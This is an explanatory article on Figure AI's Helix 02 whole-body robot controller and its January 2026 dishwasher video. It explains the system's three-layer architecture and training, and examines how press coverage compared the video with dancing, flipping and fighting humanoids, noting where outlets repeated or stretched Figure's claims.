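# How Figure AI's Helix 02 was received in early 2026, and how it was compared with acrobatic humanoid robots

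## Figure, its rivals and robot stunt videos before January 2026

Helix 02 is a neural network system that controls a humanoid robot's whole body. The Californian company Figure AI released it on 27 January 2026 with a four-minute video in which a robot unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes away across a full-sized kitchen, reloads the dishwasher and starts it. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot performed 61 actions in a row without human help. Rival makers had spent the previous year publishing videos of robots that danced, flipped and fought, and press and commentators soon compared Figure's video with these stunts. Figure encouraged the comparison by writing that most such robots replay motions that engineers planned in advance, a claim The Decoder repeated. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, reportedly called dancing robots trivial compared with intelligent control.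 Reporters also asked whether the robot would cope in a messier kitchen. People in the industry had already been arguing for months about the value of stunts.

### Figure and Brett Adcock

Adcock grew up on a farm in Illinois, studied business at the University of Florida, and co-founded Vettery, an online recruitment marketplace, and Archer Aviation, which makes electric air taxis. In 2022 he founded Figure and hired engineers from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). In January 2024 Figure agreed with BMW to bring robots into the carmaker's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Weeks later Adcock raised $675 million from investors including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, and TIME put the company's value at $2.6 billion. In September 2025 Figure (2025) announced that investors had committed more than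 $1 billion in a new round that valued the company at $39 billion, including the new money, or fifteen times its value in early 2024.

The BMW work is the best check on how Figure described its robots before Helix 02, because BMW gave its own account. The job was real, but a good deal smaller than Figure announced. In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker. A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that a single robot at a time was practising in the body shop, outside production hours, picking up metal parts and placing them on a fixture. That spring the work moved into live production, still with one robot doing that one task. The work later grew. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Forbes investigation, reports that BMW has since confirmed that Figure's robots moved about 90,000 parts and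 helped to build tens of thousands of cars.

周 also relays two reports that bear on Figure's standing at the end of 2025. The first is that the funding round behind its $39 billion valuation set aside $1.2 billion for two little-known venture firms, Parkway Venture Capital and Align Ventures. Neither had the assets to cover its share, and both filled the gap with pools of money raised for this one investment. The second is that Rob Gruendel, who had led product safety at Figure, sued the company for wrongful dismissal in November 2025. His suit alleges that Adcock asked him early that year what it would take to put robots into homes, that he drew up a plan for detecting nearby objects and not hitting people, and that Adcock then stopped answering his messages about it. These are one side's allegations, but they show that the company was already considering putting robots into homes a year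 before the dishwasher video.

### Some terms, in a kitchen

Emptying a dishwasher takes two abilities that engineers have mostly built separately. Locomotion is moving around, such as walking from the dishwasher to the cupboard. Manipulation is grasping, moving and using objects, such as lifting a wine glass out of the rack without snapping its stem. A robot that carries the glass while it walks has to do both at once, which roboticists call loco-manipulation. The two interfere with each other because a load shifts the robot's balance and a step changes what its arm can reach.

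Most current humanoids move under the control of a *policy*, a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands. For example, a policy might receive a camera image of a glass and the current angles of the elbow and fingers, then command the thumb to close slightly. A fraction of a second later, it receives new readings and issues another command. Engineers used to write equations for each movement by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains that they now train the network on many simulated runs until it balances and coordinates the body by itself.

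A vision-language-action model is a policy that also takes instructions in words. Given camera images and the sentence "put the milk in the fridge", it has to identify the milk and the fridge, then output the arm and hand movements that put the milk inside. Google DeepMind introduced models of this type in 2023.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. An operator with a headset or hand controllers makes the motion of reaching for a cup, and the robot's hand reaches for the real cup. Companies record these sessions and train policies on them, so a robot that now works alone may have learned from hundreds of teleoperated attempts. A company can also film a robot while it is being teleoperated, and viewers will find it hard to tell that a person is controlling it.

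The last distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop control. A robot working in open loop moves without correction from its sensors. If someone nudges a cup ten centimetres after the robot has planned its reach, the robot misses it. In closed loop, the robot keeps tracking the cup and steers its hand to the new position. Many robots combine the two. A dancing humanoid normally corrects its balance many times a second, so it is closed loop with respect to its own body, but it may not respond to its surroundings at all. Much of the argument about stunts depends on this difference between responding to the body and responding to the surroundings.

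Figure's first Helix, which Buntz (2025) covered on 21 February 2025, was a vision-language-action model that controlled only the upper body, including the head, torso, wrists and fingers. Figure's *Helix* describes two networks that run side by side. The larger one, System 2, has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It processes the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and condenses them into a single string of numbers. The smaller one, System 1, has 80 million parameters and turns that string and the latest camera images into movements 200 times a second. Figure trained the pair on about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour. In the launch video, two robots put away groceries that neither had seen in training, one handing items to the other. When asked for "the desert item", a robot picked up a toy cactus. Figure reports that its robots handled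 thousands of unfamiliar objects in this way but gives no success rate. The system could perform closed-loop manipulation from camera images, but it could not make the robot walk at the same time.

### The rivals and their videos of 2025

Figure has competitors on both sides of the Pacific. Boston Dynamics, owned by the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, makes Atlas, probably the best-known humanoid. Tesla is developing Optimus. 1X, a company with Norwegian roots, announced a soft-bodied home robot called Neo Gamma at almost the same time as the first Helix, and planned to rely partly on teleoperation. The Chinese makers, including Unitree, AgiBot and EngineAI, compete on price as well as agility. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for 'worker robot'* lists Unitree's full-sized H2 at $29,900. EngineAI, founded in Shenzhen in 2023, first drew attention in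 autumn 2024 with a robot that had an unusually lifelike walk.

In late January 2025, sixteen of Unitree's H1 robots performed a folk dance with spinning handkerchiefs at the Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year show on Chinese state television (martial arts followed at the 2026 gala). EngineAI's PM01 landed a front flip in February, and Unitree's small G1 landed a standing side flip in March. Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas breakdancing at about the same time. These stunts were impressive given that humanoids around 2015 fell over constantly, according to Quanta Magazine.

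Robot fights followed during 2025, when a startup called REK staged underground fight nights with G1 robots. Kalil notes in *Is EngineAI China’s Next Humanoid Robotics Giant?* that people controlled the fighters through virtual reality equipment. Such fights test a robot's balance and its ability to take a blow, but they don't show that it can decide when to throw a punch.

The most widely discussed stunt of the year came from EngineAI. On 2 December the company announced the T800, a 1.73-metre robot named after the machine in the *Terminator* films, with a video of flying kicks and kung fu moves. The video looked so smooth that viewers accused the company of using computer graphics. New Atlas reported that EngineAI first responded with behind-the-scenes footage. On 6 December it posted a video in which its chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, put on thick padding and stood in front of the robot.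 The first kick narrowly missed his face. According to Futurism, the second hit him in the torso and knocked him down, and he said that without protection anyone would have broken a bone.

The kick was a fairly effective answer to the charge of fakery, because it showed that the robot existed and was strong. It did not show whether the robot had aimed at Zhao or run through a stored movement while he stood in the way. Several firms used acrobatic demonstrations to advertise robots that they meant to sell for work. EngineAI, for example, was taking orders for the T800 as a worker robot at the time.

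### Warnings from San Francisco and Las Vegas

Three days after the kick, on 9 December 2025, two speakers at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco told the audience not to read too much into such videos. They were Deepak Pathak, chief executive of Skild AI, which makes software for controlling robots, and Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Pathak showed a video of a Skild robot skipping down a pavement and pointed out that it was interacting with nothing but the ground. A person who climbs stairs or picks up a bottle, he said, uses vision to "continuously correct" the movement. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Zhan said viral videos leave out how the makers trained the robot and whether it can work outside a controlled setting.

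*Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the second account of the session, explains the reasoning. A robot doing a backflip has to control its own body in free space, a physics problem of a kind computers handle well. A robot on a staircase or at a door has to deal with things whose shape, position and resistance are not known beforehand. Pathak and Zhan expected robots to spread first in industry and "semi-structured" places such as hotels and hospitals, and only later in private homes.

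Both speakers stood to gain if investors agreed with them. Skild makes a general-purpose "brain" for robots from any manufacturer, and buyers have more reason to want one if they believe that intelligence is harder to build than bodies. Sequoia Capital's *Stephanie Zhan* lists Zhan as a member of Skild's board and dates the partnership to 2023. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Skild*, written by Zhan, says that the firm invested in the seed round, the first money a startup raises. Neither Fortune article mentions the stake. On 14 January 2026 Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) reported that Skild had raised about $1.4 billion, with Sequoia among the returning investors, at more than three times its value of seven months earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Robot software startup Skild AI raises $1.4B round backed by Nvidia* (2026) adds that news of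 the round had leaked about a month before, which puts the fundraising close to the date of the talk.

Zhan had also seen stunts differently when she was introducing Skild, apparently counting them in the company's favor. Her 2024 post opens with robots performing "extreme parkour" and credits nearly all such advances to Pathak and his co-founder, Abhinav Gupta. The same passage also mentions robots that open doors and drawers and climb tall steps.

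People who were not selling robots or robot software made a similar argument a month later. At the Consumer Electronics Show (CES) in Las Vegas, humanoids danced, somersaulted, dealt blackjack and played ping-pong. AgiBot's X2 danced there on 5 January. Christian Rokseth, founder of the information service Humanoid Guide, told the news agency AFP that makers had shown dancing and kung fu, and added, "now show us that they can be productive". The AFP report, *Dancing isn't enough* (Chapman, 2026), also quotes Henny Admoni, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. She said many new companies claimed to be developing autonomous humanoids, but "these systems tend to be teleoperated", with a person in a suit or at the controls behind every movement. Her warning applies to chores at least as much as to dances. A film of a robot washing up is weak evidence of intelligence if somebody off camera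 is controlling it, which is why Figure stated that nobody had teleoperated the robot in its dishwasher video.

### Moravec's paradox

At the Fortune conference, Zhan summed up her case by paraphrasing the roboticist Hans Moravec, saying that what looks hard is easy and what looks easy is hard. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people struggle to do in their heads, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at marking the cats until the 2010s. Moravec thought that seeing and moving feel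 effortless, despite being intricate, because natural selection has refined them over an immense time, while abstract reasoning is recent and not all that difficult in itself.

Moravec's paradox fits the backflip less well than the speakers implied, because Moravec contrasted reasoning with the skills of the body and counted mobility, which includes backflips, among the hard skills. If a backflip is now easier for a robot than opening a door, then part of what Moravec thought hard has turned out to be tractable. Quanta Magazine credits two fairly recent changes: training by trial and error in simulation, and springy electric motors that survive the errors. Contact with objects has stayed hard. Pulkit Agrawal of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the magazine that a stiff, heavy robot that makes small errors while touching delicate things will break them, and that many robots get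 round the problem by moving slowly. Atlas is accordingly sluggish when it grasps car parts, though it is graceful when it touches only the floor. Stairs and doors were not fully solved either. In March 2026 Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, both declined to say that their flagship robots could handle any staircase or doorway. The speakers' contrast therefore has good support, but that support comes from the physics of contact rather than from Moravec's paradox.

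Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, goes further and rejects the paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested it, that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict which tasks will be hard for machines.

An informal trial that began in September 2025 partly supports his view. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought that laundry and cooking were better tests than sport and dancing, published a list of household challenges for robots called the "Humanoid Olympic Games". He expected the hardest to remain unsolved for a year or more. Within about three months, a robot from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15. One was spreading peanut butter, which Holson had assumed would require a sense of force, but the robot used only cameras.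 Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" such machines, and he cut his estimate of how long home robots would take from at least fifteen years to at least six. Concerns about reliability and safety kept him from cutting it further. He said the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting and sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data as the one before.

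## What Figure showed on 27 January 2026 and how Helix 02 works

In Figure's video, a robot walks up to a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen and takes out the clean dishes. It carries them across the room, passes some from one hand to the other, and puts them away in cabinets and drawers. Then it goes back, fills the machine with dirty dishes and starts it. When its hands are full, it bumps a drawer shut with its hip and lifts the open dishwasher door with its foot. The whole sequence takes four minutes.

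News reports gave the robot different names. *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well* (Tangermann) identified it as Figure 02, the company's second robot. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) called it by the name of its software. Figure's caption called it only "a Figure robot". It was probably a Figure 03, the company's third robot, because Helix 02 relies on cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips, and Figure describes both as new hardware on that model.

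On the day of the release, Figure posted that the robot was doing the dishes "end-to-end" and was "fully autonomous". It counted 61 actions, all in the right order, with no teleoperation, human intervention or resets, meaning that nobody stopped the run to reposition the robot or the dishes. Figure also said it believed this was the "longest horizon, most complex task" that a humanoid had completed autonomously. A task's horizon is the length of the chain of steps needed to complete it. Humanoids in factories, like the one at BMW, have worked for far longer than four minutes, but by repeating a short cycle. Further down the same page, Figure stated the record as fact, without "we believe". Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because Figure did not list the 61 actions, explain what counts as one, or give a success rate.

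Long chains of actions are hard because errors multiply. If a robot gets each action right 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the run, it will complete all 61 actions only about 54% of the time. At 95% per action, it will finish about 4% of its runs. A robot can do better if it notices a failed grasp and tries again. Figure credits Helix 02 with "implicit error recovery", which presumably means that the robot learned to do this from its training data rather than through separate programming.

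In an earlier release, *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, Figure showed the first Helix separating stacked plates, turning a glass around between two hands and fitting dishes into racks with about a centimetre to spare. It also recovered from missed grasps and collisions. The January video added unloading the dishwasher and walking between it and cabinets across the room. Figure wrote that the robot held "delicate objects" as it walked, though The Decoder noticed that the dishes were plastic.

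Four shorter clips focus on the hands. In the first, the robot unscrews a bottle cap without crushing the bottle or letting it slip. In another, it takes a single pill out of a medicine organiser, often while its hand hides the pill from the camera in its head. The other two show it pushing exactly 5 millilitres out of a syringe, which requires a steady force against a plunger whose resistance varies, and picking small metal parts from Figure's robot factory out of a pile that shifts as it reaches in. Figure says it had not shown policies that depend on touch and palm cameras before. The fingertip sensors detect forces as small as three grams, roughly the weight of a paperclip, and Figure designed them to distinguish a secure grip from one that is about to slip.

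### Why it is hard to walk with a bowl

Figure defines loco-manipulation as moving around and handling objects "as a single, continuous behavior", so a robot that stops whenever it uses its hands does not qualify.

A robot that stands still has to keep its centre of mass above its feet, and a load held in front of it moves that centre forward. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, gives Figure 03's weight as 61 kilograms and its maximum load as 20. If the robot is balanced over the middle of its feet and holds a one-kilogram stack of bowls half a metre in front of it, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 1 × 0.5 / 62 metres, or about 8 millimetres. With 20 kilograms at the same distance, it moves 12 centimetres, around half the length of an adult's foot, and the robot has to lean back to avoid falling over.

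Staying upright with a load as light as bowls is therefore easier than keeping them level, because every step jolts and turns the body that the arms are attached to. *HAFO* (2025) tested a real humanoid walking with one kilogram in one hand and then with one kilogram in each. Under a controller that used learning only for the legs, the second weight raised the error in the arms' movements from 0.28 to 0.53, while the error in walking speed hardly changed (0.49 and 0.50). The paper's own controller, which adapts to outside forces, had smaller errors on both measures.

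Engineers long avoided the problem by controlling the legs and upper body separately. According to the survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), most studies of walking kept the upper body upright and calculated only the motion of the legs, while most studies of work at a table kept the legs still. Controllers often leave out the dynamics of the arms because arms weigh little compared with the whole robot. *Balancing of Humanoid with Object Mass* (2026) criticises this shortcut for tasks in which the hands hold something. To make the separate controllers work together, engineers add a state machine, a program that switches between them according to fixed rules. Figure describes the result as "walk, stop, stabilize, reach, grasp, walk again" and says the handovers are slow, brittle and unnatural.

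Hand-written control can do better than that. *Humanoid Loco-Manipulations Pattern Generation and Stabilization Control* (2025) rederived the formulas that plan a robot's steps and correct its balance to include the forces on its hands. Earlier controllers had only approximated the vertical part of those forces. The new version worked on real humanoids moving large, heavy objects. But somebody had to work out the mechanics first, and a kitchen involves many kinds of contact, including a hip against a drawer. Figure wanted a network to learn all of this. However, according to *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026), learned whole-body controllers rarely represent explicitly how a load and a gait affect each other, which makes them less robust.

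### Following one instruction through the three systems

Helix 02 has three layers, which Figure calls System 2, System 1 and System 0. The first Helix had only System 2 and System 1. One of Figure's sample instructions, "Carry the bowls to the counter", shows how the three layers divide the work.

System 2 receives the instruction and the images of the kitchen. It has to match the word "bowls" to certain shapes in the rack and "counter" to a surface across the room. As in the first Helix, it outputs a string of numbers, called a *latent*, which the next network can use but a person can't read. The latent contains no footsteps or arm movements. In the first Helix, System 2 handled instructions like "Pick up the ketchup", and the instructions it now handles include walking to a place and going back to a particular rack. Figure doesn't give the size or speed of the new System 2. It also doesn't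 say whether the robot in the video got one instruction for the whole chore or a new one for each step, so it's unclear how much of the planning the robot did by itself.

System 1 turns the goal into movement. Its inputs are the latent, images from the head and palm cameras, the forces on the fingertips, and *proprioception*, the robot's readings of its own joint positions and motion. 200 times a second, it uses these to compute a target for every joint in the legs, torso, head, arms, wrists and fingers. For example, when the robot reaches into the rack and its forearm blocks the view from its head, the palm camera still shows the rim of the bowl and the fingertips register the first contact. The next targets can then close the fingers a little further while the knees bend to lower the hand.

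System 0 makes the body follow those targets without falling. It takes in the state of all the joints and the motion of the robot's base, and 1,000 times a second it sends commands to the actuators, the motors that drive the joints. If a foot lands on the edge of a mat and the body starts to tip, System 0 can issue five corrections before the next target arrives from System 1. Figure lists no camera images or touch readings among System 0's inputs, so the weight of the bowls can affect its commands only by pulling on the joints and tilting the body.

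The layers run at different speeds, so the fast ones can't wait for the slow one. Figure described its solution when it released the first Helix. System 2 runs in the background and keeps overwriting a latent in shared memory, and System 1 uses the latest one along with the newest images. Because the latent is always slightly out of date, Figure built the same delay into the training. If System 2 kept the first Helix's rate of seven to nine latents a second, System 1 would produce between 22 and 29 sets of targets from each one. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026), a summary of an interview from 13 February, reports that two graphics processors in the robot's torso do the computing and that the robot needs no outside network.

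The 61 actions in the four-minute video took about four seconds each on average. In the same time System 1 produced 48,000 sets of joint targets and System 0 sent 240,000 sets of motor commands, or roughly 800 and 4,000 per action. *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, a later Figure release about a two-minute job, uses a similar count when it refers to "thousands of consecutive correct decisions". The phrase makes the achievement sound a bit more improbable than it is. The number of actions is a better measure of the difficulty, because outputs five milliseconds apart are nearly the same, and a slightly wrong one does little harm because the next few correct it. If each of the 48,000 outputs were a separate chance to ruin the run, a system that got 99.99% of them right would finish less than 1% of the time.

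Figure calls all of this "a single neural system", and The Decoder called it "a single neural network". Helix 02 has three networks, and Figure trained at least the lowest one separately. They work as a single system in the sense that no hand-written program controls when the robot stops walking and starts grasping.

Figure says that the robot "maintains task state across minutes", meaning that it keeps track of its progress, but doesn't explain how. The cameras can see much of this progress, since a rack with cups in it still needs emptying. But a half-full rack can look much the same whether the robot is loading or unloading it, so the latest images may not be enough. The first Helix partly addressed this with an extra output that estimated what percentage of the current action was complete, so that the system could tell when to begin the next. Figure doesn't mention this output in connection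 with Helix 02.

### How System 0 learned to balance

System 0 has 10 million parameters, compared with 80 million for System 1 in the first Helix. Figure describes System 0's training in more detail than that of the other layers.

The training began with more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. Because a person's arms and legs differ from a robot's in length and range, the recordings first had to be converted into joint angles that the robot can reach, a step called *retargeting*. Figure then trained simulated robots in *motion tracking*, which means reproducing the recorded movements without falling over. The training method, reinforcement learning, strengthened whatever behavior brought a robot closer to that goal. Figure ran more than 200,000 of these simulations in parallel, so even at real-world speed, an hour of training would add up to almost 23 years of practice.

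A network trained only in simulation may fail on a real robot, because no simulation gets friction, weight and motor strength exactly right. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers give each simulated robot slightly different physical properties. The network has to learn to control all of them, so it should also work on a real robot whose properties fall within the same range. Figure had already used this method for an earlier controller, described in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*. The company trained the network on thousands of simulated Figure 02 robots, which faced varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves, and then ran it on ten real robots without adjusting it for any of them.

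That earlier controller could only walk. Figure rewarded it for resembling a human gait, keeping to the requested speed, saving power and withstanding pushes. Extending that approach to work around a whole kitchen would have meant devising and balancing new rewards for turning, crouching, reaching and other movements. With motion tracking, a single reward for matching the human covers everything in the recordings. This is the main attraction of motion tracking, and it explains why the robot moves so much like a person.

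Figure says that System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The line count suggests how much work went into the old controller, but we can't tell from it whether the new one falls less often, and Figure published no comparison of the two.

Tangermann took the robot's use of its hip and foot in the video as a sign that it was trained on motion-capture data. That is plausible for how the robot moved, since recordings of people would help it stand on one leg while lifting a door with the other. The recordings don't explain why it used its foot at that moment. System 0 has no access to the cameras, so the choice must have come from the layers above it.

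### "Not truly steerable"

Figure used the release to criticise other humanoids. It granted that robots had shown impressive short behaviours "like jumping, dancing, and yoga", but wrote that nearly all of them were "not truly steerable". It argued that most such systems replay planned motions with little feedback, so "if an object shifts or a contact unfolds differently, behavior collapses".

The criticism is more about what these robots would do in a kitchen than what they do on a stage, where there are usually no objects to shift. System 0 learned by imitating recorded movement, much as many dancing robots do, so the criticism is also a claim about System 1 and System 2, the upper layers of Helix 02, which respond to the surroundings.

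Figure named no rival and gave no measurements to support its claim. It also did not describe a test in which somebody moved a bowl while the robot was reaching for it, which would have shown the difference directly. The design does allow the robot to correct its reach, because new camera images and touch readings continuously update the joint targets. How well it does this depends on what System 1 learned in training.

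Nine months earlier, in *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence, another maker of robot software, had listed acrobatics and dancing alongside its own robots' laundry folding and table clearing as impressive things that robots could already do. The company wrote that the biggest challenge was to carry out even a simple task in a new place or with new objects. On that view, Figure's dishwasher demonstration in a single kitchen is also an example of what robots could already do.

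### What Figure left out about the training

The 1,000 hours of human movement taught Helix 02 to balance and move smoothly, but did not teach it where to put cups. Tangermann mistakenly attributed the robot's "dishwasher mastery" to those hours, an easy mistake because they are the only training data Figure describes in the release. System 1 had to learn what to do with the dishes, but Figure does not say there how many hours of data it was trained on, where the data came from, or whether people had teleoperated robots through the same chore beforehand.

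The first Helix had learned from recordings of teleoperated robots. To label the recordings, Figure showed clips to another AI model and asked it what instruction would have led to the action on the screen. Helix 02 may have learned in the same way, but Figure had also been working on an alternative. *Project Go-Big* announced Figure's partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to collect a very large training set. It also reported that Figure's robots had learned to navigate cluttered rooms from video that people had filmed from their own point of view, without any robot data. Figure doesn't mention this project in the January release.

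Adcock said more about why the data mattered than about where it came from. According to TBPN Digest, he said in February that the same software could do laundry and other chores at once if Figure had enough examples of them, that the company would spend at least $100 million on data in 2026, and that teleoperation could not supply enough of it. Figure gave its next demonstration in March and wrote in *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* that the robot had learned its new tasks "just by adding new data", again without describing the data.

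Figure partly answered this in September, when it published a successor called Helix 2.5 and explained how it differed from the older system. 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of that announcement, reports that Helix 02 started from a vision-language model already trained on other data, and that Figure then trained it on data from the places where it was going to work. A Chinese account, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, explicitly includes the dishwasher task in this, and Fox agrees. All three rely on Figure, which had an interest in contrasting its new product with the old one, but the admission also makes its January video less impressive, because it means Helix 02 had very probably trained on data from the kitchen where Figure filmed it.

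## How coverage set the kitchen video against backflips and fights

In January, reporters did not know that Helix 02 had probably trained on the kitchen in the video. They had the four-minute film, the clips of the hands and Figure's written announcement, and none described seeing the robot in person. Most coverage came from technology sites and newsletters. VnExpress, a Vietnamese online newspaper, seems to have been the only general news organisation to cover Helix 02 in the three weeks after its release, although Fortune and AFP had written about the gap between stunts and useful work shortly before.

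### Where the comparisons with dancing came from

Tangermann, writing for Futurism in the week of the release, described the stunts before the dishwasher. He listed backflips, punches and a robot, evidently EngineAI's T800, that kicked its maker's chief executive. He found these impressive but "not hugely practical", since most people don't have to fight off armed attackers every day, and was glad that not every maker was "doubling down on martial arts". The comparison with backflips and fighting did not come from Figure, which mentioned only jumping, dancing and yoga.

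Tangermann's objection also differs from Figure's. He asked what a backflip is good for, whereas Figure complained that robots doing such things replay planned motions and can't adapt. A robot that timed its punches by watching a moving opponent would be adapting, but it still wouldn't help in a kitchen. A factory robot is useful even if it repeats one stored movement all day.

The Decoder reported Figure's argument about control and attributed it to the company. Ngo, in VnExpress, repeated the sentence about jumping and dancing without attribution and replaced Figure's "yoga" with "moving objects", which extends the criticism to robots that do handle things. Ngo ended by crediting Figure with the view that its work marks a shift away from "choreographed demonstrations", but Figure's release contains no such statement. Ngo drew on the site Interesting Engineering for part of the article and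 may have found the idea there.

Two more outlets used "choreographed", a word Figure did not use. RoboHorizon's *Figure's Helix 02 Ditches Code for a Brain* (2026) described humanoids as good at "choreographed dances and backflips" but hopeless at chores. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* (2026) said Figure was moving away from "choreographed stunts". Both outlets chose their own examples and supported them with Figure's reasoning about separate controllers and slow handovers.

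| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Compared with | Source of the comparison | Doubts raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurism, by Tangermann | Week of 27 January | Backflips, punches, martial arts | Its own | A messier kitchen; a controlled stage |
| VnExpress, by Ngo | 29 January | Jumping, dancing, "choreographed demonstrations" | Figure, except for the last phrase | None |
| RoboHorizon | January | Dances and backflips | Its own examples, Figure's argument | None |
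| The Decoder | By mid-February | Jumping and dancing | Figure, with attribution | No error rate or number of attempts; other kitchen layouts; plastic dishes |
| eWeek | 13 February | "Choreographed stunts", a combat league | Its own examples, Figure's argument | None |

eWeek ended by directing readers to an article on a Chinese robot combat league, as evidence that China was taking humanoids "in a very different direction". The national contrast is too neat. Boston Dynamics had shown Atlas breakdancing in 2025, and EngineAI was selling its kicking robot for work.

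GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet whose analysis 36Kr republished, divided existing humanoids into dancers, which run a fixed program, and handlers, which work with their arms and use their lower body only to move around. In GeekPark's view, Helix 02 combined the two.

This describes many of the robots of 2025 fairly well, but not Atlas. In August 2025, Toyota Research Institute (2025) and Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas walking and handling objects in one long, continuous sequence. Boston Dynamics explains that the policy took in camera images, the robot's sense of its own joints and instructions in words, and controlled the full robot 30 times a second. So Boston Dynamics had taught one of the year's best-known dancing robots to work with its whole body five months before Figure's release. Figure's claim to a first therefore depends on the length and complexity of the dishwasher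 chore.

### What reporters saw and what they repeated

The video shows the robot carrying dishes across the room and using its hip and foot, and the dishes look like plastic. Reporters relied on Figure for nearly everything else, including the claim that no one was operating the robot. RoboHorizon, The Decoder, eWeek and the French technology site Aruco all repeated Figure's count of the lines of code that System 0 had replaced. Those four and VnExpress also repeated the company's count of the robot's actions, and none mentioned checking it.

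Some outlets dropped Figure's caution about its record as the story spread. Tangermann quoted the full sentence, starting with "We believe". eWeek and VnExpress left out those two words but attributed the rest to Figure, and VnExpress stated as fact in its headline that the robot had completed the "longest fully autonomous task". Aruco first presented the record as Figure's own estimate, then called it a new record, following the one AgiBot's A2 set for the longest walk. That comparison mixes up two meanings of "long", because a robot can walk for days without having to do many different things in order.

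The Decoder, the most careful of the outlets, called the demonstration a notable improvement provided the robot had really worked without human intervention, and pointed out that Figure had not revealed how many attempts the footage took. The number of attempts matters because a clean film could look the same whether the robot completes the chore in half its runs, and needs two attempts on average, or in a twentieth of them, and needs twenty. Only a robot with the higher success rate would be anywhere near useful.

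The only roboticist whose opinion appeared in this coverage was a competitor, Tony Zhao, chief executive of the home-robot company Sunday Robotics. Aruco reported that he praised Helix 02's control of the body but noted that every object was plastic. Zhao had an interest in finding fault, but The Decoder made the same observation, and readers can check it against the video. Plastic makes the job easier because a plastic cup survives a fall or a hard squeeze and weighs less than a glass or ceramic one of the same size. Clear glass is also harder for cameras to see. The video is therefore better evidence of balance and coordination than of careful handling, and the clips of the pill and the syringe show more of what the hands can do.

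Readers would have learned more from a comparison with Figure's own earlier work than from one with backflips. TIME's *Robots Doing Dishes* reported that when Figure launched its third robot in October 2025, it could load a dishwasher, but a person had to start the wash and help if the robot dropped something. In the January video, the robot also unloaded the dishwasher, put the dishes away and started the wash itself. That is substantial progress in about three months, even if the video shows only a good run.

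Both VnExpress and eWeek confused the software with the robot. eWeek wrote that Helix 02 completed the chore, and Figure had encouraged this confusion by writing that "Helix 02 unloads and reloads a dishwasher". Tangermann's mistake had more consequences, because he called the machine Figure 02 and then argued that it was no "one-hit wonder", since Figure 02 had already sorted packages, loaded a washing machine and folded laundry. If the robot in the kitchen was a Figure 03, as Aruco wrote, he was combining the achievements of two robots and two generations of software.

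RoboHorizon made a different error when it joked that System 0 had been "binge-watching humans". System 0 learned from joint angles rather than video. The joke could lead readers to think that the robot learned the whole chore by watching people, which Figure did not claim.

### The hip and the foot

The robot's hip and foot movements got more attention than almost anything else in the video. The Decoder put the hip in its headline, and VnExpress was the only outlet in the table that mentioned neither. Reporters disagreed about where the movements came from. GeekPark called the kick spontaneous, while Tangermann took the same "human-like flourishes" as a sign of motion-capture data.

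Descriptions of the movement also varied. Tangermann wrote of the robot using a "kick up" motion on the dishwasher door, while Figure wrote that the robot "lifts" it. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, from the industry newsletter Robots and Startups, introduced GeekPark's analysis with a line about using feet "to turn off the dishwasher". This was probably a mistranslation, since the Chinese verb *guān* can mean either "close" or "switch off".

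"Spontaneous" could mean that no engineer wrote a rule telling the robot to use its foot when its hands are full. This is very likely true, because learned networks determine the robot's movements. The word could also mean that the robot came up with the movement without having learned it from an example. That would be remarkable, but nobody offered evidence for it. Tangermann's explanation is also incomplete, because motion capture accounts for the style of the movement but not for why the robot made it.

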